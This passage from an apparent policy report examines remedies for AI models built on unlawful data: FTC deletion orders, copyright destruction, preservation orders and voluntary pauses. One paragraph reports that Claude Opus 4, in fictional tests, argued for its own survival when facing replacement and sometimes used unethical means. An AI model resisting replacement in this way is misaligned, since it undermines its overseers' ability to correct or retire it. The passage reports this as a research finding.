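The legal article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes between deleting a model because the company built it wrongfully and deleting it because its use hurt people. It compares the first remedy to the exclusionary rule in criminal law, which stops prosecutors from using evidence that the police obtained illegally. A court may exclude reliable evidence, and on the same principle a regulator may destroy a model that works well. The article compares the second remedy to a product recall, where the only reason for acting is the fault in the product.

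Slaughter's argument about profit fits the Everalbum case much better than the Rite Aid case. If Rite Aid had obtained written permission for every photograph, the false matches would still have hurt its customers. The comparison with a recall supports repair at least as well as destruction, because a manufacturer that recalls a car for bad brakes normally fixes the brakes and returns the car.

Deletion still made sense for Rite Aid, because much of the fault was in its poor-quality pictures of suspects. If Rite Aid had stored the pictures for five years and then switched the system back on, it would probably have accused the wrong people again. Deletion may not have affected the face recognition software, which Rite Aid had obtained from outside vendors. Unless the vendors had trained it on Rite Aid's images, they could keep selling it.

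### Why courts have hardly tested the remedy

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices but does not mention algorithms, so the agency relies on its general power to order relief reasonably related to the violation. Slaughter cites a 1952 Supreme Court decision that let the FTC "close all roads to the prohibited goal" instead of banning only the exact conduct it had caught. Phillips relied on the same line of cases when writing for the whole commission about Cambridge Analytica. Both the Cambridge Analytica order and the proposed Everalbum settlement came from a commission with a Republican majority, so the remedy did not start as a Democratic policy.

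No company has fought the remedy through the courts. Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint, and the FTC decided the case by default. Everalbum, Edmodo and Ring settled without admitting the allegations and gave up their right to appeal. A federal judge entered the agreed order in the Ring case, but a judge can approve a settlement without deciding whether the agency would have won the same terms at trial.

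A company with more to lose might well go to court. In April 2021, just before the Everalbum order became final, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency uses to seek injunctions in federal court does not allow it to recover money gained from past violations. The Court read the provision as forward-looking. A developer could argue that destroying a valuable model also takes away past gains and is therefore barred for the same reason.

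The FTC could answer that the company benefits from the unlawful data each time it runs the model, so deletion stops an ongoing wrong. This answer seems good for a model in daily use but weaker for one in storage. The agency can also issue orders through its own administrative process, as it did with Everalbum, which rests on a different provision. Still, after *AMG* the agency's lawyers would do better in federal court to describe deletion as preventing future harm, even though the moral case for it is that it takes away an unfair gain.

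A company contesting such an order would also challenge the words "in whole or in part". A judge who accepted that Everalbum should lose a face recogniser built largely on its users' photos might hesitate to destroy a general-purpose model because one training document in a million was unlawful. European regulators have to consider this question, since they may order a company to erase a model only if the order is proportionate. American regulators have not had to resolve it in their settlements.

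### The FTC changes course

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, try to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The first order the FTC set aside was a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

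The FTC had complained that some subscribers used Rytr's service to generate huge numbers of customer reviews, and that the review tool was probably useful only for producing fakes. In December 2024 Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any review-writing service and required it to keep records and report to the agency, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. The order did not require Rytr to delete a model or any data.

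Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador set the order aside on 22 December 2025. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the original complaint had not shown a violation, because it did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool. It repeats Ferguson's argument, from his earlier dissent, that the complaint's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and billboards. It also says the FTC will keep acting against people who use AI to break the law.

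This is a reason against punishing a company for how its customers might misuse a general tool. It does not directly affect Slaughter's argument, because nobody accused Rytr of training on unlawful data. It probably does not affect the Rite Aid order much either, since Rite Aid used the faulty system on its own customers.

The review of old orders could still include the deletion cases. The Everalbum order runs until at least 2041, and a future commission could cancel its remaining reporting duties but could not restore the deleted models. An official who orders a deletion makes a decision that no successor can reverse, including those who would have preferred a fine. Supporters of the remedy may like that, because a company cannot get its models back by waiting for a friendlier administration.

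A better test of the new commission's attitude came in March 2026, when the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. In 2014, OkCupid had given Clarifai, a company that develops face recognition, nearly three million users' photos, along with location and demographic data. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice*, an OkCupid founder had a financial stake in Clarifai, and the transfer contradicted the site's privacy policy. The FTC had been investigating since 2019.

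The OkCupid case resembles Everalbum's. A company had broken its promises about users' photos, the photos had helped to train face recognition, and the FTC had no power to impose a fine, as Global Dating Insights (2026) explained. But the settlement did not require anyone to delete a model. HaystackID's *FTC’s OkCupid Action Reframes AI Training Data as a Consumer Protection Issue* lists a 20-year order against misrepresenting data practices and ten years of record-keeping, reporting and monitoring. Lorrie Cranor, who directs CyLab, a security and privacy institute, criticised the lack of a financial penalty.

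The OkCupid case differs in that OkCupid did not own the models, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The agency could not easily order a company to delete a model without showing that the company had broken the law. It might instead have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete the photos and anything built from them, as it had required Rite Aid to contact its outside partners. One settlement cannot show that the FTC has abandoned deletion, but under Slaughter's principle the models should have been deleted.

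Clarifai then said it had deleted both the photos and the models trained on them anyway. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and wrote to Representative Lori Trahan's office about it on 16 April, according to a document seen by Reuters and cited in The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Other coverage, summarised in Ground News' *OkCupid, Match Pay No Fine for Sharing User Photos* (2026), said Clarifai had reportedly kept the images.

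The accounts conflict mostly because they were written at different times. The reports that Clarifai still had the photos came out before its certification, so they may have been correct then. The later account is therefore the better guide to what happened, though the only evidence that the models are gone is Clarifai's own word. Clarifai probably lost little in any case, because face recognition improved enormously between 2014 and 2026, and the company had had up to 12 years to profit from whatever it built with the photos.

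### Destruction under copyright law

The FTC mostly protects consumers from broken promises about their data, but authors and artists whose work a developer copied can sue under copyright law. Section 503 of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 503) allows a court to impound allegedly infringing copies during a case. In its final judgment, the court may order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies that infringed, and of the plates, moulds, film negatives and other articles that could be used to reproduce them.

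Congress was thinking of printing equipment, but a claimant could try to argue that a model is either a copy of a work or an article for making copies. If the model has memorised a book well enough to reproduce it, the file containing its weights is arguably both. A developer would reply that photocopiers can also reproduce books and are not destroyed for that reason. This reply is less convincing if the model already contains the text, since a photocopier can only copy a book that someone supplies.

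Even a claimant who wins that argument may not get the model destroyed. Under the statute, a judge "may" order destruction or "other reasonable disposition", and so can choose a milder remedy. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporated its work. No American court appears to have ordered a company to destroy a large language model for infringing copyright.

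The largest copyright settlement in AI so far did not require Anthropic to destroy or change its models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors alleged that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the models on books was fair use, which American law permits without a licence, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

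Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and the copies it had made from them, except for anything it had a legal duty to preserve. The settlement did not require it to delete or retrain any models. The settlement covered only past conduct, so it gave Anthropic no licence to train on the books in future, and authors could still sue over what the models produce.

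This follows from the ruling. Alsup had found the library unlawful but the training lawful, so in the court's view the models were not a wrongful gain. Someone who rejects that view will see the problem that *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* raised, because the company erased its source files but kept the models trained on them.

Copyright cases also rely more on money than the FTC's cases do. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringed, so Anthropic theoretically faced more than $70 billion in damages. That risk lets authors negotiate a payment large enough to hurt the company, and most would probably rather have $3,000 than see a model destroyed. The FTC could not threaten Everalbum with a comparable sum.

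European courts have begun to disagree about whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the photographs it was trained on. A week later, a regional court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that this counted as reproduction. It told OpenAI to stop and held it liable for damages, but did not order it to destroy the models.

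The rulings concerned different models, and both came from first-instance courts that do not bind American judges. If American courts reason as the London court did, claimants will struggle to use section 503 against a model's weights. If they follow the Munich court, a model that has memorised nine songs is a copy of them, and a judge would have to decide whether that justifies destroying the whole model.

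## The case for narrower remedies and for preserving models

A judge who decides that nine memorised songs do not justify destroying a language model still has to find another remedy. Two American law professors, Christina Lee and Daniel Wilf-Townsend, have written at length about the alternatives. Both think deletion is sometimes right, but Lee objects that it often harms the wrong people, and Wilf-Townsend argues that the loss it causes may bear no relation to the wrongdoing. Others want to keep models because a deleted model cannot be used as evidence, and Anthropic has promised to keep its old models for several other reasons.

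### Who pays for a deletion

Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* gives two examples where destroying a model is a good remedy, one because of how a company built it and the other because of how people would use it. Cambridge Analytica collected data deceptively to build its model, so the model was the whole purpose of the wrongdoing. Amazon developed, and later scrapped, a tool for screening job applicants that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool had only one sensible use, and editing it could not guarantee that it would not discriminate in some other way.

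Many cases fit neither pattern. Even if Rite Aid's face recognition had been perfectly accurate, the chain would have put the system mostly in shops in non-white areas, and some employees would have done more than the system recommended when it flagged a customer. Destroying an algorithm does not change either decision. Lee adds that Rite Aid bought its software from other companies and was not in the business of building models, so losing any algorithms made from its pictures did it no harm.

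An order to destroy a model can also harm a company that did nothing wrong. A data supplier might break the law and assure the developer that everything was legal. If a regulator then orders the developer to destroy its model, the supplier loses nothing it owns. The law of restitution, which deals with unfair gains, is much more lenient toward an innocent recipient than toward a deliberate wrongdoer.

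The damage spreads further when other businesses have built on the model. If a regulator deletes a general-purpose model because one firm's résumé screener discriminates, a harmless email summariser that relies on the same model stops working too. Regulators may struggle to find out who would be harmed. Lee mentions the "scream test", in which engineers briefly switch off a component and see who complains.

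She proposes that officials ask two questions before choosing a remedy. The first is whether it addresses the actual wrong, which means working out when the wrong happened and whether it came from the tool or from the people using it. The second is whom the remedy would harm along the whole chain of suppliers and users, and whether the harm to innocent people would outweigh the harm that prompted the case.

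Sometimes an ordinary injunction is enough. When a tutoring company's hiring software rejected applicants above a certain age, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled the case on terms that addressed age discrimination but not the software. In other cases, a court could order the company to correct a model's biased outputs, fine-tune it, or try machine unlearning. Lee is also interested in training data attribution, which estimates how much particular data contributed to an output. A court could use it to block some outputs or to calculate payments. She admits that these methods are immature, but thinks an imperfect one may still be better than deleting the model.

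A drawback of Lee's argument about innocent users is that it gives the largest developers the most protection, because deleting a model becomes harder to justify as more businesses depend on it. OpenAI could make this argument much more effectively than Everalbum could have.

### When the unlawful share is tiny

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" a "no bad bytes" rule. Taken literally, it would let a regulator destroy OpenAI's language models over one 500-word blog post used unlawfully. He thinks the FTC's orders so far were plausibly proportionate, because the models were specialised and seem to have drawn much of their value from the unlawful data. He worries more about private lawsuits, because an agency can choose not to ask for deletion, but a claimant with a small grievance could threaten a company's main asset to get a large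 settlement.

Wilf-Townsend also objects to the name "algorithmic disgorgement", because disgorgement takes only the profit attributable to the wrong, whereas deletion takes everything. This difference may help the FTC, since he argues that the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision does not rule out deletion, which is neither monetary nor retrospective.

Under his test, a judge would first roughly estimate the model's value and how much of it came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably right. If not, the judge would ask whether the company knew it was breaking the law, whether the model is still harming the claimant, how much deletion would hurt the company and the public, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

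Wilf-Townsend compares ordering a model's deletion with ordering the removal of a building that crosses a property boundary. Courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay for the land if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive, and the builder did not know about the intrusion. They are much less lenient with builders who knew. In a private case, the claimant can also accept money in return for not enforcing a deletion order. A public agency can hardly do the same, so it needs to be more careful before issuing one.

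The disproportion can be large. According to Wilf-Townsend, Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, so Shakespeare's works would be about 0.000009% of the total. If a living author had written as much, and a developer had unlawfully used all of it to train a model of GPT-4's size, that author's work would make up about the same share of the training data.

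The dollar figures that follow are illustrative. Say the model will earn $2 billion a year for two more years, and that training a replacement without the author's work would take six months and cost $200 million. (Achille and colleagues warn that retraining a large model from scratch is no trivial fix.) If every token contributed equally, the author's share of the remaining $4 billion would be

$$\$4\text{ billion} \times \frac{1.18\text{ million}}{13\text{ trillion}} \approx \$360$$

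Good prose may be worth far more than the average web page. If it is worth 1,000 times as much, the share rises to about $360,000.

| Remedy (illustrative figures) | Cost to the developer | Result for the author |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model now, then retrain | $1.2 billion, including six months of lost earnings | The developer stops using the work at once, but pays nothing |
| Retrain without the work, using the old model meanwhile | $200 million | The same result six months later |
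| Pay the author's share | $360 to $360,000 | Money, but the model may still reproduce passages |
| Filter out long copied passages | $2 million | Fewer copied passages, but no money |

Even on the generous estimate, immediate deletion costs the developer more than 3,000 times what it gained from the author. It also costs $1 billion more than retraining, and the author benefits only by getting the result six months earlier. A judge who wanted the work out of the model could therefore set a deadline for replacing the model. For one author, though, a payment and a filter seem much more sensible than either immediate deletion or a replacement deadline.

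That conclusion depends on there being only one author. If 100,000 people with equally long works had the same complaint, the unlawful share would be about 0.9% of the tokens, worth $36 million at the average rate. Retraining would then be proportionate if their writing was five or six times as valuable as ordinary text, which is quite plausible. Wilf-Townsend recognises the problem and suggests that people with small claims bring them jointly.

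He also proposes a compulsory licence, under which the developer would pay a fee each time the model produced something too similar to the claimant's work. The court could set the fee above the ordinary price to discourage copying. It would still have to decide how similar an output must be to trigger the fee, and find a reliable way to count such outputs.

In *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, Straub (2023) suggests releasing the improperly sourced algorithm or data to the public. The company would lose its exclusive advantage, and society would keep something useful. This might work for a model trained on pirated textbooks. But it would be a terrible way to treat people whose private photographs were used to build a face recogniser, because many more strangers could then use the recogniser.

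The FTC may be moving toward narrower remedies on its own. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

### Keeping evidence that people wanted deleted

Investigators may need a model itself as well as its logs, as Anthropic did after the July incidents, and a court may too. An author who says that a model memorised a novel can test the claim by prompting the model, and the developer may want to run its own tests. If the model is gone, both sides have to rely on saved outputs.

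There seems to have been no court dispute over preserving a large model's weights, but there has been one over preserving a model's outputs. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI suspected that chats deleted by users might contain a disproportionate amount of evidence of copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

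OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users, and said it was appealing the order. The order covered ChatGPT's free and individual paid versions, its Team plan for smaller businesses, and most developers who used the models through OpenAI's paid interface. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or customers whose contracts meant OpenAI never stored their data.

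OpenAI kept the logs in a separate system that only a small, audited team of lawyers and security staff could access, and only to meet legal obligations. This limited the harm, but users who had deleted an embarrassing conversation had good reason to think it was gone. They were not parties to the lawsuit and had done nothing to cause it.

The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after OpenAI and the publishers reached an agreement. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to retain what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and keep preserving outputs from agreed accounts. The saved logs stayed accessible, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. In late October, OpenAI was still storing data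 from April to September and had not given it to the newspaper.

The Times sought both the destruction of OpenAI's models and the preservation of the logs in the same case. These requests are compatible because a claimant needs the evidence before judgment and may want the model destroyed afterwards. The Everalbum order similarly required deletion but made a temporary exception for evidence.

The need for evidence is a good reason to delay deleting a model, but not to rule out deletion permanently. It also does not entitle the company to keep using the model. A court could order the developer to stop all ordinary use and seal one copy for investigators. Storing a model's weights would usually raise fewer privacy problems than storing millions of private chats. But the delay could be long. The Times sued in December 2023, and its case was still pending almost three years later.

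### Anthropic's promise to preserve

Anthropic has gone much further than a court would. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released and every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise to preserve models, beginning with safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical methods, but when the test left it none, it sometimes used unethical ones. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to behave this way if retirement is less final. That is a reasonable guess, but the announcement does not describe any test of whether models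 that know about the promise resist replacement less.

The company also wanted to reduce the downsides for users who are attached to a particular model, and to let researchers compare old models with new ones. Its most speculative reason was that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which replacement could affect.

These reasons do not all support the same policy. Researchers need the weights and a machine to run them on. Users need a working service, so a stored model doesn't help them until the company runs it again. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because users complained. If models have interests, it is hard to know whether storage serves them, since nobody knows what a model would want.

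Anthropic now interviews a model about its development and use before retiring it, and records any preferences the model expresses about future models. The company does not promise to act on these preferences. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss it. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

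Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, agreed with Anthropic that its promise was a small, cheap step, and assumed that the company had been keeping the weights anyway. His main criticism was that the guarantee lasts only as long as the company. If Anthropic fails, nobody is obliged to take over the files, though he thought it would be practical to arrange for someone to do so.

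The promise also does not cover intermediate checkpoints or experimental models that never reach significant use, though these are often the models that misbehaviour researchers most want to study. It would probably exclude the large model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments, and a model whose training the company abandoned because something had gone wrong.

Anthropic does not promise to keep old models available, because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic made an exception and kept it available, partly because it was so popular. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that the company made no similar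 commitment for future models.

Other leading developers do not appear to have made a comparable promise. When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Altman wrote that the company would keep its weights on a special hard drive for future historians, but this was an informal remark about one model. Thousands of people may hold copies of an open-weight model, so its survival does not depend on any single company's promise.

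### Two promises at once

When Anthropic made this promise on 4 November 2025, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was still in force, including the clause on deleting weights that the company could not protect. The promise and the clause both applied until version 3.0 of the policy dropped the clause on 24 February 2026.

The two promises did not conflict for most models. Claude Opus 3 was too weak to need ASL-3 security, so only the promise to preserve applied to it. Only the promise to delete applied to a dangerous model that was still in training and had not yet been put to significant use. But Claude Opus 4 was both publicly released and under ASL-3 protection. If Anthropic had failed to secure it and the interim measures had failed too, the company would have had to delete the weights under one promise and keep them under the other.

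In practice, Anthropic could have kept both promises by using sealed storage. To preserve a model, it needs only one good copy, which it could encrypt and keep on a machine with no network connection. Version 2.2 already allowed something similar as an interim measure, and as long as that worked, Anthropic did not have to delete anything. The promises would have clashed only if it could not protect even one offline copy, and a company with security that poor probably could not preserve the model for decades either.

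The contradiction remained on paper because the preservation announcement has no exception for a security failure and does not mention the deletion clause. Anthropic could have fixed this with one sentence giving priority to protection against theft. Perhaps nobody compared the two documents, or everyone involved thought deletion too unlikely to address. Either explanation would not give much confidence in a promise meant for emergencies.

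The conflict ended when Anthropic dropped the deletion clause, though it did not give preservation as a reason. The company would now break a public promise by deleting a released model for security reasons, but not by keeping it in a badly guarded data centre, which seems the wrong way round for its most dangerous models.

### What narrower remedies leave in place

People who favour destruction object that a company under a narrower order usually keeps what it wanted. A developer that pays a fee and adds a filter still has the model and, as Wilf-Townsend concedes, can use it to help train the next one. He accepts that a large enough fine could deter a company just as well as deletion, but sees no reason to expect existing damages to reach that level. Unlike Meador, Hutson and Winters want legislators to write deletion into law, to protect it from legal challenge, and regulators to use it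 more aggressively.

Measuring the wrong by the share of unlawful data also rewards companies for taking more. Everalbum used millions of faces and lost its models, but a developer that copies most of the internet can point out that each person's contribution is negligible, even though together those contributions may be most of its data. Combining claims helps only if enough people find out that the developer used their work and can prove it.

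Valuing the data is also difficult. Margot Kaminski admired both professors' articles in a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, but warned that Wilf-Townsend's test could undo one of the main benefits of deletion. Deletion spares courts from having to put a price on a privacy violation, which they find very hard and which a company with good lawyers can make harder. Kaminski also thought both articles gave too little weight to the FTC's position. The agency's use of deletion grew after it lost its power to recover money in 2021, and without deletion it may have no real penalty for a first offence.

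Filters and fine-tuning can also fail. Wilf-Townsend cites researchers who extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training data from ChatGPT, and he accepts that a determined user may get around such limits. A filter for copied text helps even less with a model that has learned from private records to guess people's health or politics. Such a model can make those guesses even about people whose records the company never had.

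Theft is a further objection to keeping models, because the chance of it accumulates with every year of storage, and Anthropic has promised to keep its models for as long as the company exists. But the harm a theft could do usually shrinks as a model ages, since anybody may soon be able to download something better. Keeping Opus 3 therefore risks very little, while keeping this year's most capable model is much riskier, at least until defences match its capabilities.

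## Does a pause restrain a developer that keeps the model?

Anthropic can store Claude Opus 3 for decades with little temptation to go back on its plans for the model, because it has better models to sell. A developer that pauses its flagship model faces more temptation. It still has everything it needs to resume using the model and can do so with almost no effort, so the pause lasts only while something else holds the company to it, such as its reputation, a law, or a condition that it cannot meet alone.

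The pauses of August to December 2026 are too recent to show how well any of these work. Some older promises were made enough years ago to see whether they were kept, and four of them concern facial recognition.

### What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft promised in 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling facial recognition. IBM went furthest. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition and opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. IBM presented this as a withdrawal rather than a pause, so he gave no date or condition for a return.

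Three years later IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics platform. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the work begins with fingerprints, then adds face matching for immigration and finally for law enforcement. The platform compares a photo of one person with a database of many people. In September 2020, IBM had described such "one-to-many" systems as the kind of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and other abuses.

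IBM denied any conflict. Its spokesman said the platform helps police and immigration staff identify suspects and cannot take in video, which a system for scanning crowds would normally need. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* covers the dispute, much of which is about what "general purpose" meant. A system built to one government's order is arguably not general purpose, so IBM can say it kept its promise. But hardly anyone who read Krishna's letter in 2020 would have expected the company to build face matching for the police. TechSpot also noticed that his post about the letter seemed to have disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, more than a year before the contract.

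A large technology company with experienced staff can re-enter a market by taking over another company's system, so IBM could return without having kept an old product. According to a contract description that WRAL TechWire (2023) reprinted, IBM was to take over the Home Office platform that Fujitsu had built, add new search functions and retire the old algorithms.

Amazon promised less, declaring a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its service for analysing images and video. It hoped that Congress would pass rules during that year. It kept selling the service to everyone else, and organisations such as Thorn could still use it to look for trafficking victims. Congress passed no rules, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium with no end date. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021) noted that the company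 gave no reason for the extension.

An Amazon spokeswoman confirmed to Wilding in 2023 that the moratorium was still in force, but she described it more narrowly than the company had in 2020. The original announcement covered "police use of Amazon's facial-recognition technology", while she said the moratorium covered police departments that use Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations.

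In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was in the "initiation" phase of using Rekognition. Computer Weekly gives the project's name as Tyr. The campaign group S.T.O.P. accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium. Amazon could argue that the FBI is a federal agency and not a police department in the usual American sense, though most people in 2020 would surely have counted it as police. It could also argue that Rekognition can pick out objects such as weapons, which does not require comparing faces. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to facial recognition, so outsiders could not know whether Amazon had broken its promise.

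Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law on the subject. Congress does not appear to have passed one. In 2023, Microsoft's website still prohibited use of its face service "by or for state or local police in the US", and in 2024 the company added a similar ban to its service for running OpenAI's models. The policy does not cover federal agencies or foreign police.

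Microsoft needed Congress to act before it could meet its condition for ending the pause, but it could try to influence what Congress did. Crockford, who directs a technology programme at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, complained that Amazon and Microsoft asked for national standards while technology companies spent millions lobbying over what those standards would contain. If a company helps to write the law that ends its pause, it has more control over the pause than it seems to.

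Amazon and Microsoft kept everything they needed to sell facial recognition to the police, but neither appears to have lifted its restriction in more than six years. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI went on selling to police throughout. This is the best evidence that a company can hold to a pause without destroying anything, even while competitors ignore it. The evidence would be stronger if the promise had cost the companies more, but police departments were a small part of either company's business. Both could also keep developing the technology for other buyers. Ring, Amazon's home security business, began offering doorbell cameras that recognise familiar faces in December 2025.

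### Facebook deletes a billion templates

Facebook destroyed some of its face recognition data. On 2 November 2021, its parent company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut down the system that recognised people in users' photos and videos. It would also delete the face templates, which the Everalbum order called face embeddings, of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had switched the system on.

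Meta said that society was increasingly worried about facial recognition and that regulators had not yet set clear rules. It also had a financial reason to be careful, because Facebook had recently settled an Illinois lawsuit for $650 million. The suit was brought under a state law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face data.

Meta kept users' photos and DeepFace, the software that produced the templates. It said facial recognition could still be useful for narrow purposes, such as letting people back into a locked account. The announcement committed Meta to deleting the templates and ending one use of facial recognition, but left it free to use the same technology elsewhere.

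In October 2024, just under three years later, Meta began testing facial recognition to catch fraudulent advertisements that use a celebrity's picture and to help locked-out users recover their accounts. When Meta's systems suspect an advertisement, the software compares the face in it with the celebrity's profile pictures, and Meta blocks the advertisement if the faces match and it is a scam. To recover an account, a user uploads a short video of their face, which is compared with the pictures on the account. Meta said it would delete the face data immediately after each comparison.

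Neither use required the billion old templates. Meta needed software that could turn a face into numbers, which it had, and a reference photo, which was already on the user's profile. If it had deleted the software and kept the templates, it would have had to build or buy a new recogniser, which normally could not have used the old templates. How easily Meta could return to face recognition therefore depended on whether it kept the software.

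The templates would not have been hard to replace. As an illustration, suppose Meta wanted a billion of them again, used ten photos of each person, and needed a hundredth of a second of chip time per photo. A thousand chips could finish in about 28 hours. The law would be a much larger obstacle. Texas and Illinois both require consent, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the old system. When Meta extended its new tools to the European Union and Britain in 2025, it asked celebrities and other users to opt in.

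Meta had said in 2021 that it might return to facial recognition for narrow uses, so it did not break its word. Deleting the templates also did some good, because for several years nobody could steal them or demand them with a court order, and Facebook stopped naming people in their friends' photos. But it did much less to prevent a comeback than the Federal Trade Commission's order against Everalbum, which required the company to delete its recognition models as well. By early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning smart glasses that could identify people in front of the wearer, which is closer to what it had given up in 2021.

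### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). It withheld the full model because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published only a version with about a twelfth as many parameters. It promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but did not say under what conditions it would release the full model.

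OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full weights on 5 November. The largest model was the same one it had held back in February, but OpenAI had since given it to outside researchers and had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector could recognise about 95% of the full model's text, though OpenAI did not think that was accurate enough to rely on alone. By August, OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that month two Brown University graduates published their own version, which cost roughly $50,000 in cloud computing.

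Each replication made the pause less useful, because OpenAI could no longer keep the capability from a determined spammer by withholding its own copy. Many researchers had thought from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. They were probably right about GPT-2, although a developer that waits nine months and sees no disaster has not lost much. The pause also did not slow OpenAI's next model. GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, followed in May 2020, and OpenAI has never released its weights.

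Anthropic had a more concrete fear when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. The company reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in important software. It gave access only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing such flaws before attackers can exploit them. The model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, attributes the decision to the large increase in capabilities.

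Anthropic said it did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but wanted to offer models of that class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted this plan and thought that giving trusted security teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. When Anthropic later announced an expansion of Glasswing, it wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

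Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. ITPro explained that when Fable's safeguards detect a risky request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). Anthropic also began keeping customers' traffic for 30 days, including traffic from businesses whose contracts had promised it would keep none.

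The safeguards changed, but the dangerous ability remained in the weights. Anthropic kept the letter of its promise about Mythos Preview by never putting it on general sale, and Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5.

Anthropic probably made the progress it had set as its own condition, though this is harder to judge. The flaw behind the June suspension counts against the company, but government testers still rated the original safeguards highly. Anthropic had set no measurable standard in April, and it alone decided that the new safeguards were good enough. In early June, an outsider could not have known whether the company had fixed the safeguards quickly or become impatient.

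### Using a withheld model in the laboratory

A release pause, even if kept perfectly, restricts only customers. Anthropic's staff can still use the unreleased model, and one of its most valuable uses is building the next model.

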